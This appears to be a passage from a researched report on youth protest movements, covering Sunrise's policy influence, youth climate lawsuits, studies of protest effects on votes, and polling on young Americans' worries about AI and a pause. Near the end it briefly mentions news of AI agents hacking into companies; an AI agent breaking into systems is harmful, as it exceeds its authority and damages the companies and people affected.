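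Sunrise had more success with the Democratic candidates for president. It endorsed Bernie Sanders in 2020 and gave Joe Biden's climate plan an F. After Sanders withdrew, Biden's campaign put Varshini Prakash, Sunrise's executive director, on a joint task force on climate policy. Biden then promised carbon-free electricity by 2035 and $2 trillion over four years, up from $1.7 trillion over ten years in his earlier plan. This is the strongest evidence of Sunrise's influence on policy, although others on the task force also wanted these changes.

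In Congress it had much less. The Democrats had 50 of 100 senators, so they used a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but is limited to taxes and spending, which ruled out an ordinary limit on emissions. They still needed every Democratic senator's vote, including that of Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state. In October 2021 five young Sunrise activists went on hunger strike outside the White House for two weeks. Manchin rejected the bill that December. He accepted a smaller one the following July, after private talks with the Senate's Democratic leader. That bill, the Inflation Reduction Act, passed the Senate by 51 to 50 and became law in August 2022, with about $370 billion for energy and climate, mostly in tax credits for clean power, factories and electric cars.

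People outside Sunrise did a great deal to make the credits possible. Congress had subsidized wind power since 1992, and the cost of solar power had fallen by more than 80% in the previous decade, so by 2022 large industries could lobby for the bill and build what it paid for. Unions and older environmental groups shaped the details. There would have been no bill if Democrats had not won both of Georgia's Senate seats in January 2021. Sunrise can fairly claim to have helped make climate the priority of the Democrats' very narrow majority, but nobody can show that they would have chosen a different priority without it.

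Republicans used the same budget procedure to undo much of the law in July 2025, and the Senate vote was again 51 to 50. The credits for buying electric cars ended that September. Wind and solar developers could still get the full credits if they started building by 4 July 2026, but anyone who started later had to finish by the end of 2027. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal power, batteries and carbon capture remained, with new restrictions.

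This case fits poorly with Patashnik's account of lock-in. The act had been creating beneficiaries for nearly three years, and most of the new factory investment was going to Republican districts. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the energy credits, but nearly all of them then voted for the repeal. Salon's *Sunrise Movement targets Dem primaries* gives an example from Lansing, Michigan, where the district's Republican congressman voted to claw back a $500 million grant that a General Motors plant had received under the act.

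Patashnik's theory can explain some of this. Three years is a short time to build a factory, and people who have not yet been hired have no jobs to ask Congress to protect. The credits that survived also went to industries with long-standing Republican allies. But party loyalty clearly mattered more than money already flowing into a district, which suggests that a law's beneficiaries will not automatically protect it.

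### Young plaintiffs

Our Children's Trust, a nonprofit law firm that began work about eight years before Thunberg's strike, has brought most of the American youth climate lawsuits. In 2015 it filed *Juliana v. United States* for 21 young people, who argued that the federal government was violating their constitutional rights by promoting fossil fuels. The case never reached trial. Appeals judges held that a court could not order a remedy as broad as a national plan to phase out fossil fuels, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court declined to revive the case.

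*Held v. Montana* went much better. Its 16 young plaintiffs brought a narrow challenge to state laws that stopped officials from considering greenhouse gases when reviewing projects such as mines and power plants. After a trial in 2023, Judge Kathy Seeley struck down two of these laws. She found that Montana's emissions were "a substantial factor" in harm to the plaintiffs, Missoula Current reported. The Montana Supreme Court (2024) upheld the ruling 6 to 1, holding that the state constitution's right to a "clean and healthful environment" includes a stable climate.

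The wording of Montana's constitution mattered more than anything the movement did. Montanans added the right to a clean and healthful environment in 1972, and the federal constitution has nothing like it. The Montana Supreme Court's ruling is more modest than its fame suggests. It lets officials and the public learn what a project would emit but does not require anyone to emit less. Eggert's *Montana Supreme Court sides with youth plaintiffs in landmark climate lawsuit* reports that the governor and Republican legislators complained that the judges had overstepped their authority. In 2025 the legislature rewrote the law on environmental reviews to limit what officials could do with the results.

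Hawaii avoided a trial in 2024 by settling with another group of young plaintiffs and agreeing to plan for a transport system with no net emissions by 2045. Jones Day's *Montana Supreme Court Holds State Constitution Includes Protections Against Climate Change* (2025) called the settlement a landmark. The state already had a similar goal, so the plaintiffs were pressing a fairly sympathetic government to meet it.

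Federal judges have remained unreceptive. Eva Lighthiser, one of the Montana plaintiffs, and 21 others sued over three of President Trump's orders to expand fossil fuel production. An appeals court rejected the case in June 2026, finding the link between the orders and the plaintiffs' injuries "too speculative". In August it refused a rehearing, which none of its judges had requested (Clark, 2026, *Appeals court rejects youth-led challenge of Trump energy orders*).

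The judges had also objected that the plaintiffs were asking them to supervise hundreds of government actions at once. So in November Lighthiser and 20 others, aged 1 to 27, challenged a single decision, the Environmental Protection Agency's repeal of most of its limits on carbon emissions from power plants. Drugmand (2026), in *Youth Launch New Legal Challenge Against Trump’s EPA*, explains that the lawyers chose the narrow target deliberately. Even if the plaintiffs win, the most they can expect is the return of a rule that was in force two years ago.

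The most ambitious case began in 2019 with the fewest people, 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific's campus in Vanuatu. They campaigned to bring climate change before the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court. They persuaded Vanuatu's government, whose diplomats spent years persuading other governments, and in March 2023 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to ask the court for its opinion. In July 2025 the judges concluded unanimously that countries have a legal duty to protect the climate, and that a country that breaches this duty may have to end the breach and pay compensation.

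Advisory opinions are not binding, so this one can affect emissions only if national courts and negotiators use it. Still, the students' part in it is easier to trace than almost anything the 7.6 million marchers did, because the students had a specific request and a government willing to pursue it. Vanuatu had good reason to do so, since rising seas and stronger storms threaten its islands.

### What survived, and why

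Climate spending that depended on future budgets fared worst. Money a company has already received is hard to recover, and a solar farm keeps running after its tax credit expires. But a bare majority can cancel credits that nobody has claimed yet and use the savings to help pay for something else, such as the tax cuts Republicans wanted in 2025.

Programmes that a president created alone ended when that president left office. In 2021, Sunrise marched for a Civilian Climate Corps, which would employ young people on conservation and clean energy projects. Congress did not fund it, so Biden set up a smaller version by executive action in 2023, and Trump abolished it on his first day back in office. Agency rules take longer to undo, but Drugmand's account of the power plant limits shows that a determined agency can do it within one presidential term. The EPA has existed since 1970, but that did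 not protect the rule once the agency's leaders wanted it gone, because an agency upholds a regulation only while its leadership or a court makes it do so.

The long-term targets have lasted longest. Germany's has outlasted two changes of government, so it technically meets the sixth rung on the ladder of outcomes. But a target for 2045 is easy for ministers to leave in place, because they will have retired by then. The yearly sector limits required ministers to act immediately, and lasted less than five years. A halt to AI training would also bind from the first day, so it would be under the same kind of pressure.

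Groups with lawyers can still use a surviving target in court. In May 2024 a higher administrative court in Berlin ruled that the German government's climate programme did not satisfy the act and ordered it to do more. Environmental Action Germany, a group founded in 1975, had brought the case. The strikers helped get the act passed, but this older group, with its legal budget, was better placed to enforce it.

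Court rulings based on a constitution are harder to undo than ordinary laws, because a government usually needs a supermajority or a popular vote to change the text. Politicians can still work around them, as Montana's did, and the German ruling left parliament free to abolish the sector limits as long as a path to neutrality remained. Outcomes also depend on what earlier generations wrote into the constitution. *Juliana* and *Held* ended in opposite ways despite having the same law firm and similar climate evidence.

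### Sunrise changes its purpose

In early 2025, soon after wildfires destroyed thousands of homes around Los Angeles, Sunrise started a campaign to make oil and gas companies pay for climate disasters. The campaign looked promising, with an unpopular opponent and a chance of winning in some states. But in an essay that Common Dreams republished, Sunrise admits that getting it onto the streets "felt like pulling teeth". Young people and local groups did not want to take part, and even the leaders felt lethargic.

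A disaster had created an opportunity, and Sunrise was in place to use it, much as Birkland recommends, but it lacked recruits. The young people it met were more worried about Trump's use of power, especially immigration raids.

Sunrise's leaders spent the summer of 2025 reconsidering their strategy. They thought that state campaigns could not keep up with the damage from federal policy, and Congress ended the clean energy credits during that time. Some of their partner organizations planned to work locally for three years and wait for a friendlier government. Sunrise's leaders doubted that elections would stay fair enough for that plan to work, and they expected the authorities to target the group itself. On 2 October 2025 they announced that opposing authoritarianism would come before any single issue. Executive director Aru Shiney-Ajay told supporters that movements that stayed "siloed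 in single issues" would lose, in a memo quoted in *Climate group broadens its scope* (Bravender, 2025).

Sunrise says that recruitment has improved since then, though its essay gives no membership figures. Its website still describes it as a climate revolution. In November 2026 it listed four current campaigns: two against the immigration enforcement agency, one on elections, and one for local versions of the Green New Deal.

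This was probably a sensible decision for the organization. Unlike many youth groups, Sunrise has survived its founders' departure from leadership, and it did so by following its members to the subject they cared about. The benefit to the climate is much less clear. A group that follows its members' attention will not defend a law after they lose interest, which is when the law is most likely to need defending. Sunrise could hardly have saved the credits, though, because it had no influence over the Republicans who were voting on them.

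Some climate activists have taken up AI as a cause. Yoder (2026), in *Climate activists take on a new foe*, reports that local fights against data centres have re-energized the movement while climate policy is stalled. William Lawrence of Michigan, one of Sunrise's 2026 candidates for Congress, told Salon that both Democrats and Republicans in the district feared data centres would raise their electricity bills. As a partner in the October walkout, Sunrise brought the AI campaign people who know how to organize large street protests and get a meeting with a presidential candidate, but Sunrise had decided a year earlier to stop putting any single issue first.

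## Measured effects of protest on voters, parents and legislators

The German Greens doubled their vote in the European election of May 2019, two months after the first global school strike. The strikes may have won them those votes, or growing worry about the climate may have led teenagers to strike and their parents to vote Green. Comparing places with large and small protests is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because places with large protests usually differ from others in ways that also affect how people vote.

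Ideally, researchers would choose towns at random and hold protests only in those. The review *Do protests work?* found no such trial of real protests. The next best option is a natural experiment, which uses chance variation to separate cause from coincidence. Natural experiments on protest usually use variation in rainfall.

### Rain on the Tea Party

On 15 April 2009, the deadline for American tax returns, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended rallies of the Tea Party, a new conservative movement against taxes and government spending. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compares counties that got at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with counties that got less. It adjusts for each county's usual chance of rain, because wet places may vote differently from dry ones. After that adjustment, which counties got rain that day should be close to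 random.

Rain cut attendance by about half. In the House elections a year and a half later, the share of the population voting Republican was 1.04 percentage points higher in dry counties than in wet ones. Dry weather had added marchers equal to 0.082% of the population, so the effect per marcher is:

1.04 ÷ 0.082 ≈ 12.7

Each extra marcher therefore seems to have brought the Republicans about a dozen votes, with a margin of error from roughly four to 21. Attending a rally doesn't win that many votes by itself. But the dry counties also had more local Tea Party organizers the following year and about twice the attendance at the next round of rallies, so a good first rally probably led to a lot of later work.

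The rallies also seem to have affected Congress. The American Conservative Union, a lobbying group, scores members from 0 to 100 on selected votes. In 2010, members from dry districts scored three to four points higher, or about one more conservative vote out of 24. Democratic members from dry districts were also 9.4 percentage points more likely to retire, but only about 12 of the 256 Democrats in the data retired, so a few personal decisions could have produced that figure.

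These results fit poorly with Lohmann's theory that officials treat turnout as information. A careful official would allow for the weather, since a small crowd in a downpour may reflect as much anger as a large one in sunshine. The difference between dry and wet districts should also have shrunk as officials learned more about their voters, but it did not. Madestam and colleagues argue that the rallies worked mainly by introducing strangers who then formed local groups. Pinckney (2019) used weather to study the 2017 Women's March, a movement on the other side of politics, and also found that it helped start local organizing. If this is right, a campaign gains more from collecting names at a march than from announcing how many people came.

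### The trouble with rain

The calculation assumes that rain affected votes only by changing the size of the rallies. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* reviewed 289 studies that used weather in this way and found 194 variables that researchers had linked to weather. Rain might affect the outcome through any of these variables, and many of the links were strong enough to overturn published results.

Many of those routes seem unlikely here, because one wet day in April 2009 should not have changed much by November 2010. Press coverage is harder to dismiss. Newspapers covered the rallies less where it rained, so part of the effect may have come through the press. In that case the rallies still mattered, but the estimate of a dozen votes per marcher is too high.

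A second problem is that neighbouring counties get rain at the same time and also tend to vote alike, so 2,758 counties provide far fewer than 2,758 independent observations. *Spurious Weather Effects* shows in simulations that standard tests can report a nonexistent effect in up to 99% of cases.

To check for this, Madestam and colleagues repeated their analysis with rain on 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008, when there were no rallies. For the Republican vote share, 9.1% of those days gave a result at least as large, in either direction, as the day of the rallies, so by the usual 5% standard the effect on votes could be due to chance. The effects on attendance (1.0%) and on all the outcomes combined (2.9%) met that standard. The rallies probably did help the Republicans, but the estimate of votes per marcher is very uncertain.

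### School strikes and the German Greens

The closest evidence on youth protest comes from Germany, since many of the school strikers there were too young to vote. In *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting*, Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2024) collected the dates and places of 3,906 climate protests in 2019. They then used mobile phone data to estimate how many people had travelled from each county to a protest, and compared these estimates with the change in the Green vote across 960 county results in European, state and federal elections up to 2021.

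The Greens gained 0.76 percentage points more where participation was one standard deviation higher, which is roughly the difference between an average county and an unusually active one. That is about 5% of the party's 15.4% average vote share in the previous elections. Most of the gain came from people switching parties, with no clear rise in turnout. Before the strikes, the Greens had not been gaining faster in the counties that later protested most, which makes it less likely that those counties would have shifted toward the party anyway.

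Fabel and colleagues also used rainfall on the first global strike day to estimate the effect. A method that allows for similarity between neighbouring counties gave a gain of 0.43 points, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 0.85. The standard method gave a gain of 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Because the two estimates differ by a factor of five, they provide little evidence about the size of the effect, and the support for the finding comes mostly from the comparison over time.

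The phone data are also a weakness, because they record unusual numbers of journeys to a place with a protest, and some of those travellers may have been going to a concert. A larger limitation is that comparing counties can't detect an effect that reached the whole country. The share of Germans who named the environment among the most pressing problems rose from around 10% to almost 60% during 2019. If television coverage of the strikes caused much of that rise, the strikes' total effect on the Green vote was far larger than 0.76 points, but it may have been no larger if concern about the environment caused the strikes instead.

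Repeating protests seems to increase their effect on voters. In *Repeated Exposure and Protest Outcomes*, a working paper, Valentim compared changes in the Green vote in German districts with and without Fridays for Future protests. He found that local protests raised the Green vote and repeated protests raised it further. Climate Emergency Fund (2026), which funds climate protest and so has an interest in the result, puts the gain in the 2021 election at 2.16%, with roughly another 0.5% for each additional protest, but does not make clear whether these are percentage points. The main weakness of the comparison is that a town able to hold ten strikes probably has a university or an active Green branch, so its vote might have changed differently even without the protests.

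Valentim's result concerns voters, who may have missed or forgotten the first march. A campaign could therefore have good reason to repeat a protest even if, as Lohmann's model implies, officials discount the second one.

The Greens' gains did not last among young voters. DW's *Why are young German voters abandoning the Greens?* reports that only 11% of voters aged 16 to 24 chose the party in the 2024 European election, 23 points fewer than in 2019. By then the Greens were in government and had to answer for prices and heating rules. In another paper, Valentim, Tom Arend and Fabio Ellger found that Green success led to a backlash among conservative voters in Germany.

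### What children can do to their parents' views

Fabel and colleagues also analyzed a daily poll with 76,563 respondents. Where protest participation was one standard deviation higher, people living with children under 18 were 0.46 percentage points more likely to say they would switch to the Greens. Adults without children at home showed no measurable change. The effect is small, but the difference between the groups is informative because a general shift in local opinion should have affected both. Parents may have listened to their children, or they may have paid more attention to a protest that took students out of their children's classes.

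An experiment in coastal North Carolina gives more direct evidence that children can change their parents' minds. Lawson et al. (2019) randomly assigned middle school science teachers to teach a climate course or carry on as usual. As part of the course, the children, aged 10 to 14, did a field project and interviewed their parents. The researchers contacted the parents only through surveys.

Researchers measured concern on a scale from −8 to +8 in 238 families. Parents in both groups became more concerned, but the increase averaged 4.29 points more among those whose children took the course. Daughters had more influence than sons. Fathers and conservative parents, who started out least concerned, changed most. For a campaign that needs conservative votes, this is among the most encouraging results in the research on young people's influence.

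The study was also small. The researchers randomized only 26 teachers, five of whom dropped out after a hurricane disrupted their lessons, and fewer than half of the households they could have surveyed took part. The control teachers taught the course in the second year, so some of the comparison is between different school years. The lessons were taught on a coast already threatened by rising seas. Lawson et al. did not measure whether any parent voted differently. A teenager who comes home from a march may also be less persuasive than one who comes home with a school project.

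The October AI walkout was poorly suited to produce this effect, because most of its listed sites were universities and many students live away from their parents. A walkout by high school pupils would be more likely to produce it.

### Registration after Parkland

Organizers of the Parkland marches wanted young people to register and vote. The data firm TargetSmart compared new registrations before and after the shooting in 39 states and found that the share from people under 30 had risen by about two percentage points. The comparison had no control group. Registration drives usually grow as an election approaches, and turnout rose in every age group that year, so the figure cannot show how much the marches added.

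Most studies with a comparison group measure the effect of shootings rather than protests. Hans Hassell, John Holbein and Matthew Baldwin, in *Mobilize for Our Lives?* (2020), compared communities before and after school shootings with communities that had none, and found little or no effect on turnout or election results. *Violence and Voting in the United States* (2022), by Laura García-Montoya, Ana Arjona and Matthew Lacombe, found that the Democrats' vote share rose by almost five points in counties that had suffered a rampage shooting. Hassell and Holbein then reanalysed the data and found that the effect largely disappeared once they accounted for existing trends in those counties. Their reanalysis is persuasive, and it leaves no good evidence that school shootings have a lasting effect on elections. A national march might still have an effect, even if local shootings do not.

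### Fourteen waves of protest, one clear effect

Gethin and Pons (2024), in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, studied 14 waves of American protest. They tracked online activity, opinion polls and votes around the start of each wave, and compared places with more and less protest. The protests caused a lot of internet activity but hardly changed opinions or votes. The one exception was the Black Lives Matter movement after a police officer killed George Floyd in 2020, which changed views on racial discrimination and won votes for the Democrats. Another study, described by PsyPost, also found that the Democrats gained 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points in counties with at least one such protest.

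A revised version, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, covers 2017 to 2022 and also examines politicians' behavior. The 14 waves included protests over gun control and the environment, so the null results apply to the kinds of movement most often cited as models for AI campaigners.

These findings deserve more weight than any study of a single movement. Researchers tend to study famous protests, and journals prefer papers that find an effect, so single-movement studies probably overstate how powerful protest is. Gethin and Pons studied nearly every large protest wave of the period, including the forgettable ones. Their method is good at detecting a change in opinion soon after a march, but it can easily miss a local group that forms there and wins a council seat four years later, which is how the Tea Party rallies seem to have worked.

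*Do protests work?* is more optimistic. It puts the probability that protests work in some contexts at 90%, based on five natural experiments that mostly use rain, but notes that the results may not generalize. Both conclusions can be true, because a march can change votes even though the typical American march of recent years did not. An organizer should expect a week of online attention from a march unless there is reason to think it will be different.

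The Tea Party and the German strikers each had a party that clearly stood for their demands, so newly convinced voters knew whom to vote for. Many American movements lack that advantage. Supporters of a pause on AI, for example, have individual allies such as Sanders but no party.

### Violence, disruption and the radical flank

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the best-known study of whether protest tactics matter, compared presidential votes in counties near to and far from Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. Nonviolent protests raised the Democratic vote share in nearby counties by 1.6 to 2.5%. They won the most favourable media coverage when police or white mobs attacked the marchers. Violence by protesters shifted coverage towards crime and disorder.

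Wasow tested whether violence changed votes by using rainfall in April 1968, when riots followed the murder of Martin Luther King. Places with heavy rain had fewer riots. Wasow estimates that the riots moved between 1.5 and 7.9% of white voters to the Republicans, probably enough to elect Richard Nixon. The range is wide, and the method is open to the same objections as the Tea Party study because it depends on where rain fell in a single month.

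Violence does not always have this effect. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found that support for spending on public schools rose among both Black and white voters nearby after the 1992 Los Angeles riot. Los Angeles voters in 1992 may have been more willing to see a riot as a complaint about conditions than most white Americans were in 1968.

Few AI campaigners propose violence, so the more practical question is how a movement's disruptive wing affects support for its moderates. Researchers call this the radical flank effect, and it can be positive or negative. Herbert Haines popularized the idea in the 1980s after finding that donations to moderate civil rights groups had grown as more radical groups became prominent.

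Experiments suggest that disruptive protest reduces support for the groups that use it and can increase support for moderate groups in the same movement. In six experiments published in 2020, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people supported a movement less after reading that it had used extreme tactics such as blocking a highway. In 2022, Feinberg, Willer and Brent Simpson published two experiments in which 2,772 people read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. When the other group used radical tactics, support for the moderate group rose because it seemed reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. A pause campaign's demand to ban superintelligence may therefore not make a licensing bill look moderate unless the campaign also uses disruptive tactics, which would reduce its own support.

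People in these experiments read a short description and answered at once, which is very different from being stuck in traffic caused by a protest. Markus Ostarek and colleagues studied a real protest. They surveyed 1,415 British adults before and after Just Stop Oil, which opposes new oil and gas projects, blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. But everyone in Britain could see the same news, so the study had no unaffected group for comparison.

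*Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support* (Streyczek, 2025) compared Germans interviewed just before and just after local protests by Last Generation, a group that blocks roads, with people interviewed at the same time in areas without protests. It found no significant change in support for the Greens or in worry about the climate. But only 29 protests met its conditions, and the results are compatible with anything from a five-point loss for the Greens to a seven-point gain. Opinion also shifted a day or two before the protests, which suggests that climate news was influencing both the public and the activists. In a simpler study, that shift could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the protests.

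Politicians seem to prefer peaceful protests. Leuschner (2024) described imaginary housing protests to Belgian local politicians, who were most willing to meet the protesters and take up their cause when the protest was peaceful. This may be because they expected more of their own voters to be at a peaceful protest. In an earlier experiment with Belgian politicians, Wouters and Walgrave found that large numbers and agreement among the protesters were most persuasive. However, politicians' answers to a researcher have no consequences for them, and neither experiment measured how they later voted.

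### Why these methods rarely reach the law

Almost all of this research measures opinions, votes or roll calls within about three years of a protest, largely because of the method it uses. A natural experiment compares many places that differ by chance, such as counties with and without rain on the day of a protest. A federal law applies to every county at once, so comparing counties cannot show whether protests led to it. Measuring whether protests helped a law survive for decades is harder still, because thousands of other events will have affected any later repeal vote.

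The Tea Party illustrates the difference between swaying legislators and changing what becomes law. Its activists spent the rest of 2009 fighting President Obama's health care bill. Even if their rallies led members from dry districts to cast one more conservative vote in 24, the bill passed in March 2010 and is still law. German politicians responded to the strikes in a way that committed them to even less. Fabel and colleagues found that members of parliament posted more about the climate on Twitter when protest in their constituency was high, and that Green members, who already agreed with the strikers, responded most.

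According to a summary reposted online by relianceschool, a review of research on climate activism found moderate evidence that activism affects voting and policymakers' attention, but less evidence that it leads directly to new policy. Few researchers have a way to test for a direct effect on policy, so the limited evidence does not show that activism fails to have one.

Jon Agnone's *Amplifying Public Opinion* (2007) compared the number of environmental protests in the United States with the number of environmental laws Congress passed between 1960 and 1998. Congress tended to pass more of these laws when there were more protests, particularly when public opinion was already favourable. But the study had only 39 yearly observations, and other changes over the period could explain part of the pattern. It also did not examine what happened to the laws after they passed.

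The best case of a measured link between unrest and a lasting law comes from England, where farm labourers rioted in 1830 over low wages and the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), mapped the riots and found that constituencies close to them elected more supporters of parliamentary reform the following year. The new Parliament passed the Great Reform Act of 1832, and no later government reversed it. The act gave the vote to much of the middle class, but most farm labourers could not vote until 1884.

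## How worried young people are about AI, and how many turn out

Most recent waves of American protest barely changed public opinion, but AI campaigners may not need to change it much. By June 2026, more than half of Americans under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, although few had marched against it. However, people who worry about AI may not want a pause, and those who want one may still vote on other issues, such as grocery prices, and not march.

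### Young Americans have caught up with their elders

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report the results of Pew's survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. Among those aged 18 to 29, 55% were more concerned than excited, up from 47% a year earlier and 31% in 2021. Only 11% were more excited than concerned.

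Pew Research Center (2026) puts the margin of error at 1.8 percentage points for all adults. It is wider for the under-30s alone, so a change of a few points between two years may be chance, but a rise of 24 points in five years is far too large to be. Older people's concern rose mostly between 2021 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT appeared, and has since fallen among those aged 50 to 64. Young people's concern is still rising, though it is no higher than that of people aged 65 and over, of whom 59% are mainly concerned. But Pew Research Center's *Younger adults are more wary of AI’s potential impact on society* (2026), which reports a February survey, found young people warier than older groups about what AI would do to society and to them personally over the next 20 years.

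Much of this worry is about work. In Pew's June survey, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Gen Z, roughly people born after 1996, was the generation most pessimistic about jobs. In the Harvard Youth Poll, which surveyed 2,024 Americans aged 18 to 29 between 30 September and 7 October, 64% called AI replacing jobs a serious threat to their long-term financial security, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (2026).

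*Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) describes a survey by the polling firm Generation Lab of 1,075 people aged 18 to 34, conducted from 29 July to 4 August. In it, 27% believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Only 3% meant themselves. One laid-off person can have dozens of friends, so the 27% is weak evidence of how many jobs have been lost. Talev notes that research suggests a smaller share.

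There is less evidence from other countries, but it is similar. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) found pessimism about jobs and inequality in a survey of adults in 37 countries. *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission has found the same fear among younger workers. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* cites a survey in which 35% of graduates thought AI was threatening their career prospects.

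### Worry about jobs is not worry about extinction

A campaign to stop superintelligence needs people to worry about systems that do not exist yet, and young voters seem less worried about those than older voters are. Yale Youth Poll's *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026) surveyed 3,429 registered voters in March, including 2,008 aged 18 to 34. Misinformation and people ceasing to think for themselves were the two biggest worries about AI, both among young voters and in the full sample. Young voters worried far more than the full sample about AI's effect on the environment, but put less emphasis on superintelligence, cyberattacks and the loss of blue-collar jobs.

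People who joined the October walkout gave similar reasons. News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) quotes a senior in mathematics and computer science at the State University of New York's Purchase campus who feared that AI would take entry-level coding jobs. Another participant complained that students could no longer write basic essays without AI. A freeze on training would only partly address either problem, because models already on sale can write code and essays.

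Young people are also the heaviest users of the technology they criticize. In the Yale poll, 19% of those aged 18 to 34 had never used AI, compared with 41% of those 65 and over. In Talev's poll, 61% had used ChatGPT in the past month, and 71% were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year before. McClain and Park report that adults under 30 are as likely to say chatbots hurt their creativity as to say chatbots help it.

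Frequent use seems to soften people's views only slightly. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,320 Americans a question that was apparently about how much the government regulates AI. Among heavy users, 63% answered "too little" and only 6% answered "too much". Among people who did not use AI at all, 71% answered "too little". Regular users also have no obvious reason to oppose a pause, because they would keep the chatbots they already have.

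### How many want a pause depends on the alternative

In the Annenberg survey, 74% of 18-to-29-year-olds answered "too little", compared with 68% of all respondents. The survey included only 213 people of that age, so the margin of error is about six points and young people may not differ from other adults. But a clear majority of them want more regulation of some kind.

Support for a pause is harder to judge because the best figures cover adults of all ages and vary greatly with the question asked. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the nonprofit that called for a pause in 2023, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on development until it is proven safe. Respondents could also support slow, heavily regulated development, and nearly three-quarters did, so many must have backed both.

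The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). When the only choices were a temporary ban and no rules at all, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no rules. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%.

A pause campaign can truthfully claim the support of about two-thirds of the public, but perhaps only a fifth would choose a ban over strict standards. If young voters think the same way, a legislator could satisfy most of them with licensing or compulsory testing, without stopping any training runs. This is good news for campaigners who would accept a regulator, but the two-thirds figure greatly overstates the support for those who think only a halt is safe.

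### AI comes far down the list when the young vote

The Harvard poll shows that a common worry can still be a low priority. *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump* (Peck and Talev, 2026) reports that three other threats to respondents' financial security ranked ahead of AI. The cost of living came first, with 79% calling it a serious threat, followed by the power of large corporations and trade wars, both at 68%. Among registered voters with at least an even chance of voting, 91% said the cost of living was important to their vote and 88% said the same of government corruption.

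Polls that make people rank issues put AI much lower. In March, the Yale pollsters showed voters pairs of issues from a list of 30 and asked which mattered more to their vote. Voters of all ages chose AI 24% of the time, placing it third from the bottom. Young voters had the same leading concerns as everyone else, plus housing. Alliance for Youth Power's *September 2026 youth survey* (2026), which YouGov carried out among 3,310 voters aged 18 to 29 in battleground states, also found the economy, inflation and corruption at the top. The text of its report mentions Gaza, which about 10% named as a top concern, but not AI.

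A week after the walkout, on 26 and 27 October, Generation Lab polled 919 college students and recent graduates aged 18 to 29 (Lotz and Talev, 2026, *Pre-midterm polls signal youth vote U-turn*). Four percent named AI as the biggest threat facing America. The top two answers were President Trump, at 33%, and the cost of living and income inequality, at 25%.

Harvard's 64% and Generation Lab's 4% differ mostly because Harvard's respondents could call many things serious threats, while Generation Lab's could choose only one as the biggest. Some who chose the cost of living may also have been thinking of jobs AI could take. Even so, 4% is very low for a subject with a national protest movement. A politician reading these polls would conclude that young voters dislike AI but will vote on other issues.

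### The warnings of September 2026

PauseAI's British branch grew slowly for three years and then very quickly for a fortnight. The sudden growth was due to someone outside the campaign, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked for three years on the early stages of model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned, and wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reported that the post had 104 million views by the following day, although one person can account for several views. *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Coxon also called for more coordination across the industry and argued that companies should not settle safety questions among themselves.

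The resignation was harder to dismiss because a senior colleague who had stayed at Anthropic partly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI act as people intend), put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) stresses that this was a personal opinion and that experts disagree about both the likelihood and the timing. That weekend the heads of large AI companies also warned about superintelligence, and news stories about AI agents hacking into companies came out at about the same time.

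*Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up within days. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, credited Coxon and said huge numbers were joining for the first time. Laiba Rehman, a volunteer who has paused an astrophysics degree at the University of Leicester, told Huck about helping to organize an emergency protest after Coxon resigned. Campaigners gathered outside Downing Street in the middle of the month.

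Birkland's focusing events are disasters, but in September nobody had died, and the most prominent warnings came from people who build AI. The episode still supports the idea that a campaign does some of its best work before such an event, because PauseAI already had a name, a website and a few experienced organizers when new recruits came looking. If another researcher resigns with a similar warning, fewer people will probably hear about it, unless something has visibly gone wrong in the meantime.

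### Counting the marchers

Only PauseAI UK's protests have a usable series of turnout figures. Its first, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, drew two people, Miller and the organizer, Alistair Stewart. In February 2026, more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's London offices to those of Google and Meta. On 21 November, about 1,000 marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. The article describes most of them as young but cites no survey, and it gives no source for the turnout figure.

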